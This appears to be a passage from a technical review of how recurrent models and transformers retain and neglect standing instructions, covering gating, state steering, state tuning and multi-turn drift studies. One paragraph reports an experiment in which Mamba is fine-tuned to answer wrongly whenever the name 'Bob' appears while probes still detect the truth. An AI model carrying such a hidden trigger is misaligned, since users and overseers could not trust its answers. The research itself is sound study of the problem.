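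In the prompts Arora and colleagues printed, the repeated version repeats the document and also puts the question before the first copy, while the standard version has only an unfinished sentence at the end for the model to complete. The result therefore combines the effects of repetition, of putting the question first, and of stating it more clearly. Clarity may matter a good deal, because these models weren't trained to follow instructions. On the encyclopedia passages, a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba gave irrelevant answers 54% of the time with the standard prompt and 30% with the repeated one, but the share of replies that merely repeated the text rose from 6% to 11%.

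Reading a prompt twice doubles the processing but doesn't enlarge the state. In a timing test on 32,768-token prompts, the Based model took 9.0 milliseconds to read them twice, while an optimised version of attention took 107.8 milliseconds to read them once.

Arora and colleagues also built a model, JRT-RNN, that gets a similar benefit from one copy of the prompt. In each linear-attention layer, every token in the first 1,024 positions reads from a sum over all of those positions, including later ones. The vector that a word at the start of the prompt passes to the next layer can therefore reflect a question at the end. On a similar set of tests, JRT-RNN averaged 49.5, compared with 42.6 for Based and 51.4 for a transformer. Part of this score came from repeating short documents to fill the 1,024 positions; with blank padding, the average would have been about 47.5. JRT-RNN fell further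 behind the transformer on longer texts. On medical-device documents, it trailed by 15.8 points at about 1,000 tokens (67.7 against 83.5) and by 24.5 at 2,000 (55.2 against 79.7). It still did much better than Based, which scored 36.1 at 2,000 tokens.

Boesch and Wee point out that models reading in both directions don't need a second copy, because their backward pass reaches the question before the text.

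A model can also write down what it needs before answering. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Recall with Reasoning*, fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba to begin by summarising the parts of the text relevant to the question. On a test of memory for chat histories of about 10,000 tokens, it scored 27.6%, compared with 18.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. At 100,000 tokens, it scored only 9.8%, compared with 8.0%, probably because a summary can't restore what the state has already lost. Splitting the history into parts and summarising each one raised the score to 11.4%, but splitting lowered the score of the model without summary training from 8.0% to 6.6%.

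### A phone book with the name given first

Waleffe and colleagues found that Mamba models made mistakes even when the prompt named the person before the phone book began. Yarden and colleagues later traced such mistakes through the model step by step, providing the clearest evidence on what goes wrong when the question comes first.

They used the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 from Waleffe and colleagues' study and Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt explained the task, gave two example entries, and named the target person twice. A phone book followed, with 20 to 200 entries for the first model and up to 500 for Codestral-Mamba, which was more accurate. The prompt then repeated the request, and the model had to give the person's ten-digit number.

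Accuracy fell steadily as the phone book grew, even though the state had ample room for a ten-digit number, which takes only about 33 bits.

The researchers then added the word "target" in front of the right entry and changed nothing else. This more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. The prompt had already named the person, so the added word only repeated that information right next to the number. Accuracy still fell as the phone books got longer, but much less steeply.

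The researchers then tested whether the model had failed to store the number or failed to read it back. They gave each entry one of 20 professions instead of a phone number and copied the recurrent state after the target entry and at later points in the list. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the target's profession from the state. With the flag, the profession was easier to recover and could be recovered from earlier layers. At least part of the problem therefore arose while the model was writing to the state or keeping what it had written. A linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so this test alone doesn't prove that the state had lost the profession.

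The selection gates showed a matching difference. A useful gate opens wider for the digits of the target's number than for those of other numbers, and the gates did this much more clearly when the flag was present.

The next experiment tested whether the gates caused the difference in accuracy. Yarden and colleagues ran the model on the same phone book with and without the flag and recorded the gate values at the ten digits of the target's number. They then reran the unflagged version with the flagged version's gate values at those ten tokens, and accuracy rose almost to the level of the flagged version. The opposite substitution reduced the flagged version's accuracy to the level of the unflagged one. The phone books had 150 entries for the 8-billion-parameter model and 400 for Codestral-Mamba, so changing the gate values at ten tokens among thousands transferred nearly the whole effect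 of the flag.

Finally, they multiplied the gates at the same ten tokens by a constant. Large factors brought accuracy close to 100%, and factors below 1 could bring it close to zero. The researchers had to specify where the number was, so this is not a practical fix. But it shows that the model can keep the number and read it back if it writes the number strongly enough.

### Relevance reaches the gates too late

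A Mamba gate depends only on the current token's vector, so it can't favour the target's number until earlier layers have recorded in that vector that the entry matches the request. Yarden and colleagues measured how many layers this takes.

With the flag, linear classifiers trained on the vector of each entry's last digit could tell the target entry from the others after one or two layers. Without it, their accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten layers. In the same test on the gate values, the difference between target and other entries began to appear at about the same layer as in the vectors, but took roughly another ten layers to become clear.

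To find out which layers mattered, the researchers repeated the gate substitution in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on. Accuracy improved gradually, mostly across the early and middle layers. In the earlier of these layers, the gates did not yet reflect relevance well, so those layers had processed the number much like any other. The gates in deeper layers could pick out the right entry, but by then several layers that the answer depended on had already written it too weakly.

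Substituting the whole vector at those ten tokens gave nearly the same pattern as substituting only the gates. The vector also determines where a layer writes in its state and what it reads out, so this result suggests that the gates were the main problem.

Yarden and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may not teach the model to combine distant information early enough, or that computing the gate from a single token's vector may be a design mistake. Their results are consistent with both explanations. A first-layer gate can't respond to a name hundreds of tokens back, whatever the training, because no earlier layer has added that information to the token's vector. The second delay seems more likely to come from training. A Mamba gate and the classifiers both start from a linear combination of the entries in the token's vector, so if a linear classifier can detect the relevant entry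 at a given layer, a gate in that layer could in principle detect it too. However, the gates also serve other purposes, and the researchers did not train a model to see whether this delay would disappear.

*Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) proposed a different design, in which the gate depends directly on the state. In *Where Should a Gate Look?*, Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of gate on a task in which a trigger token appears twice and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. They proved that a layer whose state is a single number can solve this task for any vocabulary and length if its gate depends on the state. The trigger pushes the state to a high value, which opens the gate for the next token, and storing that token nearly closes the gate again. If the gate depends only on the current token, a one-number layer fails on some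 sequences even with three possible tokens and a length of five, because it has to treat a token the same way whether or not the trigger came just before it.

The proof does not apply to a complete Mamba layer, whose short convolution lets the gate depend on the preceding few tokens as well. But state-dependent gates also did much better on this task in larger trained models. Gates based on the current token did better at copying marked tokens from among irrelevant ones, where the token itself shows whether it matters. Combining the two gave the best results overall. However, state-dependent gates can't be trained with the fast parallel method that Mamba uses, although slower parallel methods may still work. In Zattra and colleagues' design, each gate also depends on only one entry of the state, so an instruction stored in one entry couldn't directly open the gate of another.

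### From a phone number to a system prompt

Yarden and colleagues tested lookup in an artificial list, so applying their diagnosis to system prompts is an inference. The diagnosis fits some instructions better than others.

The instruction "Answer only in French" mainly has to stay in the state while the model reads the emails. The model needs much the same facts from them whichever language it will write in, so the instruction doesn't have to change what the model stores. "List every payment deadline in the thread" has to stay in the state and also affect how the model stores each later token. When a date appears 3,000 tokens later, the layers have to identify it as a deadline and store it strongly.

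If information about what is relevant reaches the gates as late as it did in the phone-book test, the lower layers will store the deadline just as they would without the instruction. The model might then remember the instruction but forget the deadline.

Opening the gates wider for relevant text could also weaken the model's memory of the instruction. In a Mamba head with $A = -1$, ten tokens with a gate of 0.1 leave 37% of the head's earlier content, while ten tokens with a gate of 0.5 leave under 1%. That loss did no harm in the phone-book experiment because the prompt repeated the request at the end. A system prompt usually appears only once, so the model would have to keep the instruction in heads whose gates stay nearly shut.

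Real instructions differ from the phone-book task in ways that could make them easier or harder to follow. The phone-book entries all looked alike until the model compared the names. In an email, a phrase such as "payment is due by" marks the date as important, much as the flag did, so a gate might respond to it without any instruction. But deciding whether a sentence breaks a confidentiality rule requires more interpretation than the exact name match in the phone-book task, and so might take more layers. Training on conversations with system prompts might help, although Codestral-Mamba showed the same pattern as the other model despite its instruction training. Yarden and colleagues did not test Mamba-3, because no large Mamba-3 models were available.

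More direct evidence about instructions comes from *VisualRWKV* (Hou, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which compared three input orders in an RWKV-based model that answers questions about images. Putting the instruction both before and after the image worked best, putting it only after the image came second, and putting it only before the image, like a system prompt, worked worst. This last order needs the least memory for the image, because the model can select what is relevant to the instruction as it processes the image, but that advantage evidently did not make up for the distance between the instruction and the answer.

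Hou and colleagues attribute the poor result to the model forgetting the instruction while it processed the image. Their scores measure only whether the answers were right, so the model may instead have kept the instruction and failed to act on it. The results also come from a single run of each version.

The images suggest repeating a system prompt's instruction after the text as a simple remedy. Reminders also help transformers, even though their cache still holds the original instruction. A reminder may be enough for a rule such as "answer only in French", but for the payment deadlines it comes too late to change what the model stored in its state while reading the emails. Repeating the emails along with the instruction would give the model another chance to store the dates, but it would have to process another 4,000 tokens.

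## How purely recurrent models represent and follow a task

A model can follow the instruction "answer only in French" without storing the exact wording, as long as it retains the choice of language. If recurrent models do store tasks in this compact form, their poor recall of exact wording may not make them poor at following instructions.

### Learning a task from examples

The earliest evidence comes from *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Given "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:", for instance, it should write "chien" without being told to translate.

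Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, gave pretrained models five examples each of 27 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. The largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, did about as well as the transformers GPT-J and Pythia and came close to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Mamba also beat RWKV-4 models of similar size.

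In a second experiment, Grazzi and colleagues trained small models to infer a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs. Mamba matched a transformer on linear functions when the prompt had up to 40 examples, the number used in training. With more examples, Mamba got much worse in all three training runs, while the transformer barely changed in two of its three. When they read predictions from Mamba's middle layers in prompts with 160 examples, they found them better than the final output. The later layers had made good predictions worse, so a shortage of memory can't fully explain the failure.

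Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, trained small models from scratch on a wider range of tasks.

| Task to infer from the prompt | Mamba compared with a transformer |
|---|---|
| Linear functions and small neural networks | About equal |
| Small neural networks, with intermediate steps shown | About equal |
| Linear functions, with 90% of the examples replaced by one fixed dummy | Better |
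| Sparse parity | Mamba learned it, the transformer stayed at chance |
| Linear functions, with half the examples replaced by varied dummies | Worse |
| Decision trees | Worse |
| Rules of an artificial language | Worse (87.8% against 98.9%) |
| Returning one of 32 stored vectors | Much worse |

In sparse parity, the input is a list of ten entries, each either +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of two of them. The model has to work out which two. The transformer failed even with 24 layers and a million training steps, while a two-layer Mamba succeeded.

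Mamba tended to do well on tasks where a few numbers can summarise all the examples, such as the 20 weights of a linear function. It did worst when it had to return one particular item. An instruction like "Answer only in French" is more like the first kind of task. The test with 90% dummies is also encouraging, because the model had to keep its estimate of the function through a lot of irrelevant input. But the dummies were all identical, so they were much easier to ignore than 4,000 tokens of email would be.

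### Function vectors

These scores don't show how the model represents the task internally. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) looked for *function vectors*, vectors inside a model that represent a task such as "translate into French". They used a method that Todd and colleagues had developed for transformers.

To extract the vectors, they ran many prompts for the same task, each with ten examples, and recorded the output of every head at the last token. They then averaged each head's outputs over the prompts:

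$$\bar a_h^{\,\text{task}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} a_h(p)$$

Here $a_h(p)$ is the output of head $h$ on prompt $p$, and $N$ is the number of prompts. Because the prompts contain different words, averaging mostly cancels out the effects of those words and leaves what the prompts share, which is the task.

Most heads have little to do with the task, so the researchers tested which ones matter. They scrambled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If this raised the correct answer's score, that head carried information about the task. They ranked the heads by this effect, averaged over tasks.

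Two further tests used the top 2–20% of heads. In the first, the researchers gave the model a prompt with no examples and added each head's average to its output at the last token. If "dog:" now produces "chien", these averages are enough to specify the task. In the second, they kept the examples but replaced each head's output with its average over all tasks in the same category, which removes information specific to the task being tested. A drop in accuracy means the model was using those heads. For comparison, the researchers used random heads from outside the top 20%.

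Wang and colleagues used 33 tasks. Seventeen were word and fact tasks, including English–French translation, whose answers come from what the model learned in training. The other 16 required reading a text, for example to judge whether a post is hate speech. The table gives F1 scores with no examples and with 16 correct examples.

| Model | Design | Word and fact tasks | Reading tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
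| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Transformer | 24.8 → 68.0 | 33.8 → 48.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Transformer | 36.1 → 69.6 | 27.7 → 38.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Transformer | 24.2 → 72.7 | 28.7 → 37.9 |
| Mamba-1.4B | Recurrent | 13.9 → 62.4 | 34.6 → 36.4 |
| Mamba-2-1.3B | Recurrent | 20.5 → 60.7 | 34.1 → 34.5 |
| Hymba-1.5B | Hybrid | 23.1 → 60.4 | 32.9 → 39.6 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | Hybrid | 25.0 → 62.6 | 34.5 → 35.0 |

On word and fact tasks, Mamba and Gemma each gained 48.5 points from the examples. On reading tasks, the two recurrent models, Mamba and Mamba-2, gained almost nothing, while the transformers gained 9 to 15 points. The recurrent models can still learn an unfamiliar rule. When the researchers consistently swapped the labels, for example using "hate" to mean "not hate", 16 examples raised Mamba's score from 35.2 to 42.4 and Mamba-2's from 35.8 to 40.3.

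Inserting function vectors, which are compact representations of a task, raised the scores of the transformers and Mamba on word and fact tasks. A Mamba model can therefore do at least some tasks from such a vector, without examples or instructions in the prompt. In the hybrids, most of the benefit came from the attention heads.

Mamba-2 was the exception, since inserting the vectors hardly helped it, although disrupting the same heads hurt it about as much as it hurt the other models. Wang and colleagues suggest that its heads are too small to hold a task individually. Mamba-2 may instead spread each task over many heads, which a method that ranks heads one at a time could miss. The comparison with Mamba is also uneven, because Mamba has one head per layer, so each of its function vectors is the output of a whole layer.

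Inserting function vectors had erratic effects on reading tasks and lowered Qwen's score. A rule about the output language probably resembles the word tasks. But following an instruction like "don't reveal anything confidential" requires judging the content of a text, and function vectors explain little of how models do that.

These experiments also provide little evidence about persistence. A function vector is a layer's output at the last token, and the researchers inserted it right where the answer begins, so the recurrent state did not have to carry it through any later text.

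### Adding an instruction to the state

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, changed the recurrent state itself. One of their models was a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 that they had fine-tuned on chat data. They took its state for the prompt "Use French." and subtracted its state for "Write in English." They then asked for a story about dogs and, at the last token before the reply, added a multiple $m$ of the difference to the current state:

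$$S' = S + m\,(S_{\text{French}} - S_{\text{English}})$$

With $m = 0.5$, the model wrote a story in French about a dog called Harry. The request was in English and didn't mention French, so the instruction must have come from the change to the state. This is the most direct evidence that a recurrent model can follow an instruction without reading its words in that conversation.

Steering methods usually add a vector at every token while the model writes. In this case, one addition was enough to produce a French story, of which about 70 words were published. The added content may not have lasted that long, because once the model has written "Il était une fois", those words are in its state too and make more French likely even if the original addition has faded. A harder test would be to add the vector before the 4,000 tokens of English email and check the language of the summary's first word.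 Paulo and colleagues did not try this, and they published sample stories without counting how often the method worked.

Some samples suggest that a strong addition can override the request. When the researchers steered the model towards the style of a text message with $m = 1$, it wrote mainly about a new pair of AirPods and mentioned a dog only in a hashtag. With $m = 2$, it wrote just "U ok?"

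They also tested steering on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as consenting to being changed. Adding a vector to the state shifted the answers of both RWKV-5 and a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. Steering the residual stream at the same time increased the effect only slightly, perhaps because whatever enters the residual stream also changes the state.

Another of their experiments shows that a recurrent model can hold information that its output contradicts. They fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear classifiers on the model's residual stream, using easier prompts without "Bob". On harder prompts with "Bob", the best classifier still separated true from false answers with a score of 0.78, where chance is 0.5. The experiment tested facts rather than instructions, but it suggests that instruction neglect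 can occur in a purely recurrent model too.

### Training the starting state

A recurrent model normally starts with a state of all zeros. *State tuning* replaces the zeros with values learned from examples of the desired behaviour, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Adaptable Symbolic Music Infilling with MIDI-RWKV* (2025) uses this to adapt a music model to a particular style. According to that paper, the trained state draws out what the model has already learned and doesn't teach it anything new. This makes the trained state much like a system prompt, except that it consists of learned values instead of text.

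It also fades like one, because every later token can shrink or overwrite part of it.

*State Tuning* (Liu, Li and Lin, 2025) applied the method to RWKV-7 and reported gains on four standard tests, for example from 69.1% to 76.0% on MMLU. But each tuned score is 1.10 times the untuned score, to within rounding. Independent measurements would rarely produce this pattern, so the table is weak evidence that the method works. The table also doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

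The best measurements come from hybrid models. *S0 Tuning* (Young, 2026) trained only the starting states of the 24 Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5-4B, using about 48 correct solutions to programming problems. The model then solved 72.2% of new problems on the first attempt, up from 48.8%.

Young then compared the model's predictions with and without the trained state. By the end of the prompt, the direct influence of the starting state had fallen to 0.03%. Yet in one run, the trained state turned 27 failed solutions into correct ones, and 23 of these differed from the failed version at the first character. Young attributes this to a small initial difference that grows into a different solution as the model writes. Even a slight influence can determine the first character when two options are almost equally likely, and everything the model writes afterward builds on that character.

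If this also holds for language, a faint trace of "French" might be enough to change the first word from "The" to "Le", after which the reply would tend to stay in French. After thousands of tokens of English, though, "The" may be so much more likely than "Le" that a faint trace would not be enough.

A variant that kept the signal strong by adding a learned value to the state at every token gained 27.1 points, only slightly more than the 23.5 from the starting state alone. But Qwen3.5-4B also has eight attention layers, whose caches may have preserved early effects of the starting state. A purely recurrent model has no attention caches, so it might benefit more from the repeated addition.

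### Following instructions in practice

There are few usable instruction-following scores for comparing recurrent models with transformers. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports only general tests because its models had no instruction tuning. On nine tests in English, the 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7 averaged 71.5%, about the same as Qwen2.5-3B (71.4%) and better than Llama-3.2-3B (67.8%), but none of these tests measures whether a model follows a standing instruction.

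Even as a comparison of general ability, these figures reflect differences in training as well as architecture. RWKV-7 was trained on 5.6 trillion tokens, including those used to train the older RWKV-6 model it started from, and some documents appeared two or three times. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Meta made the small Llama by cutting down a model with 8 billion parameters and training the smaller model to imitate the original. Each developer also chose its own example conversations for instruction tuning. If Falcon Mamba 7B or xLSTM 7B, another large recurrent model, scored below a transformer of the same size, the cause could likewise be the architecture, the pretraining text or the instruction tuning.

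Paulo and colleagues compared steering in a fairer pair of models, a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and a transformer of about 3 billion parameters. Both were pretrained on the same text, and the researchers fine-tuned them on the same chat data but did not test how well they followed instructions.

There also seems to be no published test of whether a purely recurrent model can obey one instruction over many turns of conversation. The nearest evidence comes from a retrieval test in which Peng and colleagues hid a key phrase in a long text made of one repeated sentence and then asked for it. The 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 always found the phrase in texts of up to 19,600 tokens, and the 2.9-billion-parameter version did so up to 35,000. A recurrent state can thus hold something as short as an instruction for the length of a long conversation, at least when the text in between is repetitive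 and a question at the end prompts the model to recall it.

A proper test would need to control even the first token of the prompt. Peng and colleagues examined 142 passages where the model had to produce the first word, which appeared nowhere else in the text. The smallest RWKV-7 model got 9.2% right, but 36.6% when the prompt began with the marker that separates documents. The next size up improved from 28.9% to 48.6%. A transformer with 0.5 billion parameters went from 47.9% to 54.9%, which was not a statistically significant change. If a system prompt began "French replies only" and the developer left out the marker, a small RWKV model might fail to recall the word "French".

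## How transformers neglect instructions they still store

A transformer that keeps its full key-value cache retains the instruction "answer only in French" but can still stop following it. The instruction may get too little attention in a long text, other content may compete with it, or training may not have taught the model to prioritize it.

### Attention dilution

In the simplest case, an attention head gives every token the same weight. An instruction of $m$ tokens in a text of $t$ tokens then receives the share

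$$\frac{m}{t}$$

A 20-token system prompt gets 2% of the head's attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.5% in a text of 4,000.

Trained heads don't weight all tokens equally. If every instruction token scores $s$ higher than every other token, the softmax gives the instruction the share

$$\frac{m e^{s}}{m e^{s} + (t-m)}$$

When $s = 0$, this reduces to $m/t$. Each time the text doubles in length, the lead that instructions need to get half of the attention rises by only about 0.7, so a head that has learned to pick out instructions can still attend to them amid a great deal of ordinary text.

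Text that resembles the instruction draws more attention away from it than unrelated text does. Suppose a prompt has one instruction token and 4,000 email tokens whose attention scores are each 10 lower. The instruction gets 85% of the attention and the emails get 15%. If just one later token scores as high as the instruction, perhaps because it names another language, the instruction's share drops to 46%.

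### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this problem in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the last message it had received with a probe question and scored the answer with a short program. For the prompt "Always reply in French", one probe asked what the chatbot does in London as a tourist, and the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

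In 200 conversations between two copies of the same model, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt better, but its score still fell by 10%.

Li and colleagues then tracked the share of attention that one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt in 12 conversations. The share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Uniform dilution would instead produce a smooth decline with every new token, whoever wrote it.

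They offer a geometric explanation for the flat stretches. In a simplified transformer, the vectors of tokens the model writes point in roughly the same directions as those of the system prompt, whereas a user's text can introduce new directions. But the proof assumes most of its conclusion, because it takes for granted that every attention head keeps vectors within the existing range of directions.

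The researchers describe their observation as "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and falling attention, but they didn't measure both in the same model. They measured the drift in a 70-billion-parameter model and the attention in a single head of a 7-billion-parameter one.

Their next experiment is better evidence about the cause of drift because it changed attention directly. They increased the system prompt's share of a head's attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. For example, $k = 0.5$ turns a share of 4% into 20%. This made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its prompt more consistently but lowered its MMLU score somewhat. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked about as well, and better late in the conversation. Extra attention can therefore reduce drift, but it might do so by compensating for a failure with some other cause.

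### Rules over 50 turns

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on much longer conversations in *SEQUOR*. They collected rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" from real chats, 1,446 in all, covering style, language, format and length. They then built 1,400 conversations of 50 turns around these rules. One of the eleven models, GPT-oss-120B, also judged every reply. A reply counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force.

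| When the rules appeared | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

Part of the extra loss with three rules follows from arithmetic. If a model's success rate on each rule falls from 95% to 85%, and its failures on different rules are independent, its success rate on all three falls from 86% to 61%. But that can't explain why adding rules one at a time did more damage than giving all three at the start, since three rules applied by the end in both cases.

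Some of the models had short context windows, and Canaverde and colleagues dropped the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew the window. A rule from the first turn may therefore have been missing, in which case failing to follow it would be forgetting rather than neglect. The random condition avoids this problem because every rule in force had appeared within the previous 15 turns. Accuracy in that condition still fell by 27% on average, although more rules may have been in force in the later turns.

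In some conversations, a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level at each replacement, even at turn 41, so a long history doesn't by itself prevent a model from obeying a rule. But accuracy often fell faster after each replacement than it had at the start.

Uniform dilution predicts the opposite, that accuracy starts low after a late replacement and then barely changes. If all turns are equally long, a rule from turn 1 loses 90% of its share of attention by turn 10, while a rule from turn 41 starts with a tiny share and loses only 18% of it by turn 50. Competition fits the observed pattern better. A new rule benefits at first from being in the latest message, but after a few turns it has to compete with old rules and the dozens of replies that complied with them. This is an inference, because Canaverde and colleagues did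 not remove the old replies to see whether accuracy recovered.

Kutomanov (2026, *Instruction Capacity*) points out that the judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of replies that followed the rule, which is as large as the smallest declines. However, the judge saw only the reply and the rule, not the conversation. If its error rate was the same at turn 1 and turn 50, it would have made the measured declines slightly smaller rather than created them.

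### How many rules a model can follow at once

Rules such as a word limit and a ban on commas all constrain the same text, so each new rule also makes the task harder. Kutomanov designed a test to avoid this. The prompt lists word replacements, such as "lake" to "stone", and then gives a meaningless string of words. The model has to copy the string and make every replacement. No rule affects any other, and a program can check each word.

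GPT-4o mini, the only model tested, could follow up to 37 or 38 word-replacement rules and still get 95% of the replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19 rules. These estimates come from 2,958 prompts with 642,430 replacements. The full list of rules appeared directly above the text, so the limit doesn't depend on a long conversation.

In one respect, these rules are easier to apply than a standing instruction, because the word "lake" in the text is a cue for the rule about "lake", whereas an English email contains no cue for "answer only in French". The capacity of 37 rules therefore measures associative recall during a long piece of writing more than it measures how many system-prompt rules a model can obey.

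Kutomanov also reviews a test of ordinary formatting rules by Harada and colleagues. GPT-4o followed a single rule 94% of the time. With ten rules at once, it followed each one 85% of the time but followed all ten in only 21% of its replies. If failures were independent, it would follow all ten in $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%, of its replies. A model can thus break at least one rule in most of its replies while neglecting each rule only occasionally.

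### Repeating an instruction but not following it

None of these tests measured whether the models could still repeat the rules they broke. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Han, 2025) compared how well models repeat instructions with how well they follow them, using about 1,100 conversations in which later requests depend on earlier instructions. In one task, the user asks the model to keep something secret and later requests an email in which the secret would naturally come up. In another, the user states a diet and later asks for the recipe with the fewest calories.

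Many older conversation tests don't require a model to retain anything from earlier turns. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of two-turn conversations, GPT-3.5 scored 7.81 out of 10 on the second turn when given the whole conversation and 7.80 when given only the last message.

In Han's tests, GPT-4o's scores fell on five of the nine tasks as conversations got longer. Another task asked it to repeat an earlier instruction, such as the third one. It did this word for word in 61% of cases, and most of its other answers were close to the original. GPT models were good at repeating instructions but worse at keeping secrets. Han concludes that the models retained the instructions but failed to track and follow them.

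The conclusion is plausible, but Han's evidence for it is indirect. Han measured repetition as a separate task, not on the replies that broke an instruction, so the instructions GPT-4o failed to follow might be the same ones it couldn't repeat. Zhu and Yuan avoid this problem by copying the conversation and asking about the broken rule, which models could still state in most cases.

Han also shows attention maps for two failures by a Llama 3.2 model in which the relevant earlier text got little attention. In one, that text was the request for secrecy. Without similar maps for successful replies, we can't tell whether the relevant text gets more attention when the model succeeds.

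### Old values that return

Unlike a delta-rule layer, a transformer cannot overwrite what it has stored. If a user writes "answer in French" and later "answer in German", both instructions remain in the cache, and the model has to determine which one applies each time it generates text.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) measured how well models handle this kind of update. The prompts gave each of 46 categories a succession of values, such as "moraine", then "plain", then "valley" for the category "landform". The model had to report the last value for each category. The number of values per category ranged from 3 to 400.

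Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so it dropped about as much between 4 and 40 updates as between 40 and 400. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the right one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the list, and with the most updates, the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the text.

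Attention produces this kind of error when it matches on content alone. If 400 values share a key and nothing else distinguishes them, the latest gets 1/400 of the attention, or 0.25%. To favor the latest, the head has to use position as well, and the earlier values draw much more attention away from it than unrelated text does.

Larger models resisted the interference better, while the length of a model's context window made no significant difference. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped only slightly, even though that instruction was still in the cache when they failed to follow it.

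To separate interference from length, Wang and Sun also kept the list of updates the same and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got almost everything right with two categories but less than 5% with all 46. Length and the number of old values can't explain that difference, because both stayed the same, but the model had to track and write out more. The clearest evidence for interference is therefore that wrong answers were so often overwritten values.

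### Finding the right item and still giving the wrong answer

Wang and Sun's results don't show whether the model attended to an old value or attended to the right one and then used it badly. To find out, Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, looked inside 15 transformers with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters as they did the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory. For each letter in a series, the models had to decide whether it matched the letter $N$ places earlier.

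The hardest letters were *lures*, which match a letter at a nearby but wrong distance. With $N = 2$, the typical model wrongly answered "match" for 79% of lures one place off, but for only 4% of other non-matching letters. Still, the models had mostly kept the instruction, since in 76 of 90 combinations of model and $N$ their answers fitted the correct distance better than any other.

Gong identified the five attention heads that mattered most in each model and checked where they attended when the model made a mistake. When models missed a true match, these heads had usually attended to the right letter. In the median model, they attended elsewhere in 16%, 7% and 8% of the misses at $N = 2$, 3 and 4.

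In over 90% of the false matches on lures, by contrast, the model attended more to a neighbouring letter than to the one $N$ places back. But a linear classifier that read the model's internal activations correctly identified 95% of these lures at $N = 2$, so the model still had the information it needed to reject them. Its answers did not reflect that information, much as in instruction neglect.

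Gong then intervened in two ways, measuring the effect with $d'$, a score of how well a model separates matches from non-matches, where 0 is chance. Sharpening the main heads' attention raised $d'$ by 0.05 in the median case. Removing half of the information about the identity of each competing letter raised $d'$ by 0.60, with improvements in 42 of 43 cases. Removing an equal number of random dimensions had no effect.

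The second intervention left only the right letter intact, so it may also have helped by making that letter stand out. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, did not fit the pattern. Its main heads attended elsewhere in 68% of misses at $N = 2$ and 51% at $N = 3$. Disabling those heads did less harm than in smaller models, so other heads may have contributed more. Reducing the competing information still helped the model, raising its $d'$ from 1.60 to 3.38 at $N = 3$.

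Competition also occurs in models without softmax attention. Gong trained small recurrent models with 512-dimensional states on the same task. An LSTM solved it at every distance, but a selective state-space model like Mamba fell from 8.2 at $N = 1$ to 2.9 at $N = 6$.

### When drift levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift does not keep growing. They tested three open models in two settings. In one, the model rewrote a passage eight times under fixed rules, which included using exactly three bullet points and a formal tone, while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In the other, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard.

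At each turn, they measured how far the model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1. The distance fluctuated around a steady level in both settings. To explain this, they propose that something pulls the model back when it strays too far. They fitted the change from one turn to the next as

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

where $D_t$ is the distance at turn $t$. A negative $b$ means that a large distance tends to shrink, and the distance settles at $-a/b$.

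The fitted values of $b$ were negative, but random variation alone would also make them negative. If the distance at each turn were an independent draw around a fixed average, an unusually high value would normally be followed by a lower one, and $b$ would be −1. Without reminders, the fitted values were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. With reminders, one model had a value of −2.44, which would make deviations grow from turn to turn instead of shrinking. The data therefore support the claim that the distance stays around a steady level over a short conversation, but not the claim that a force keeps it there.

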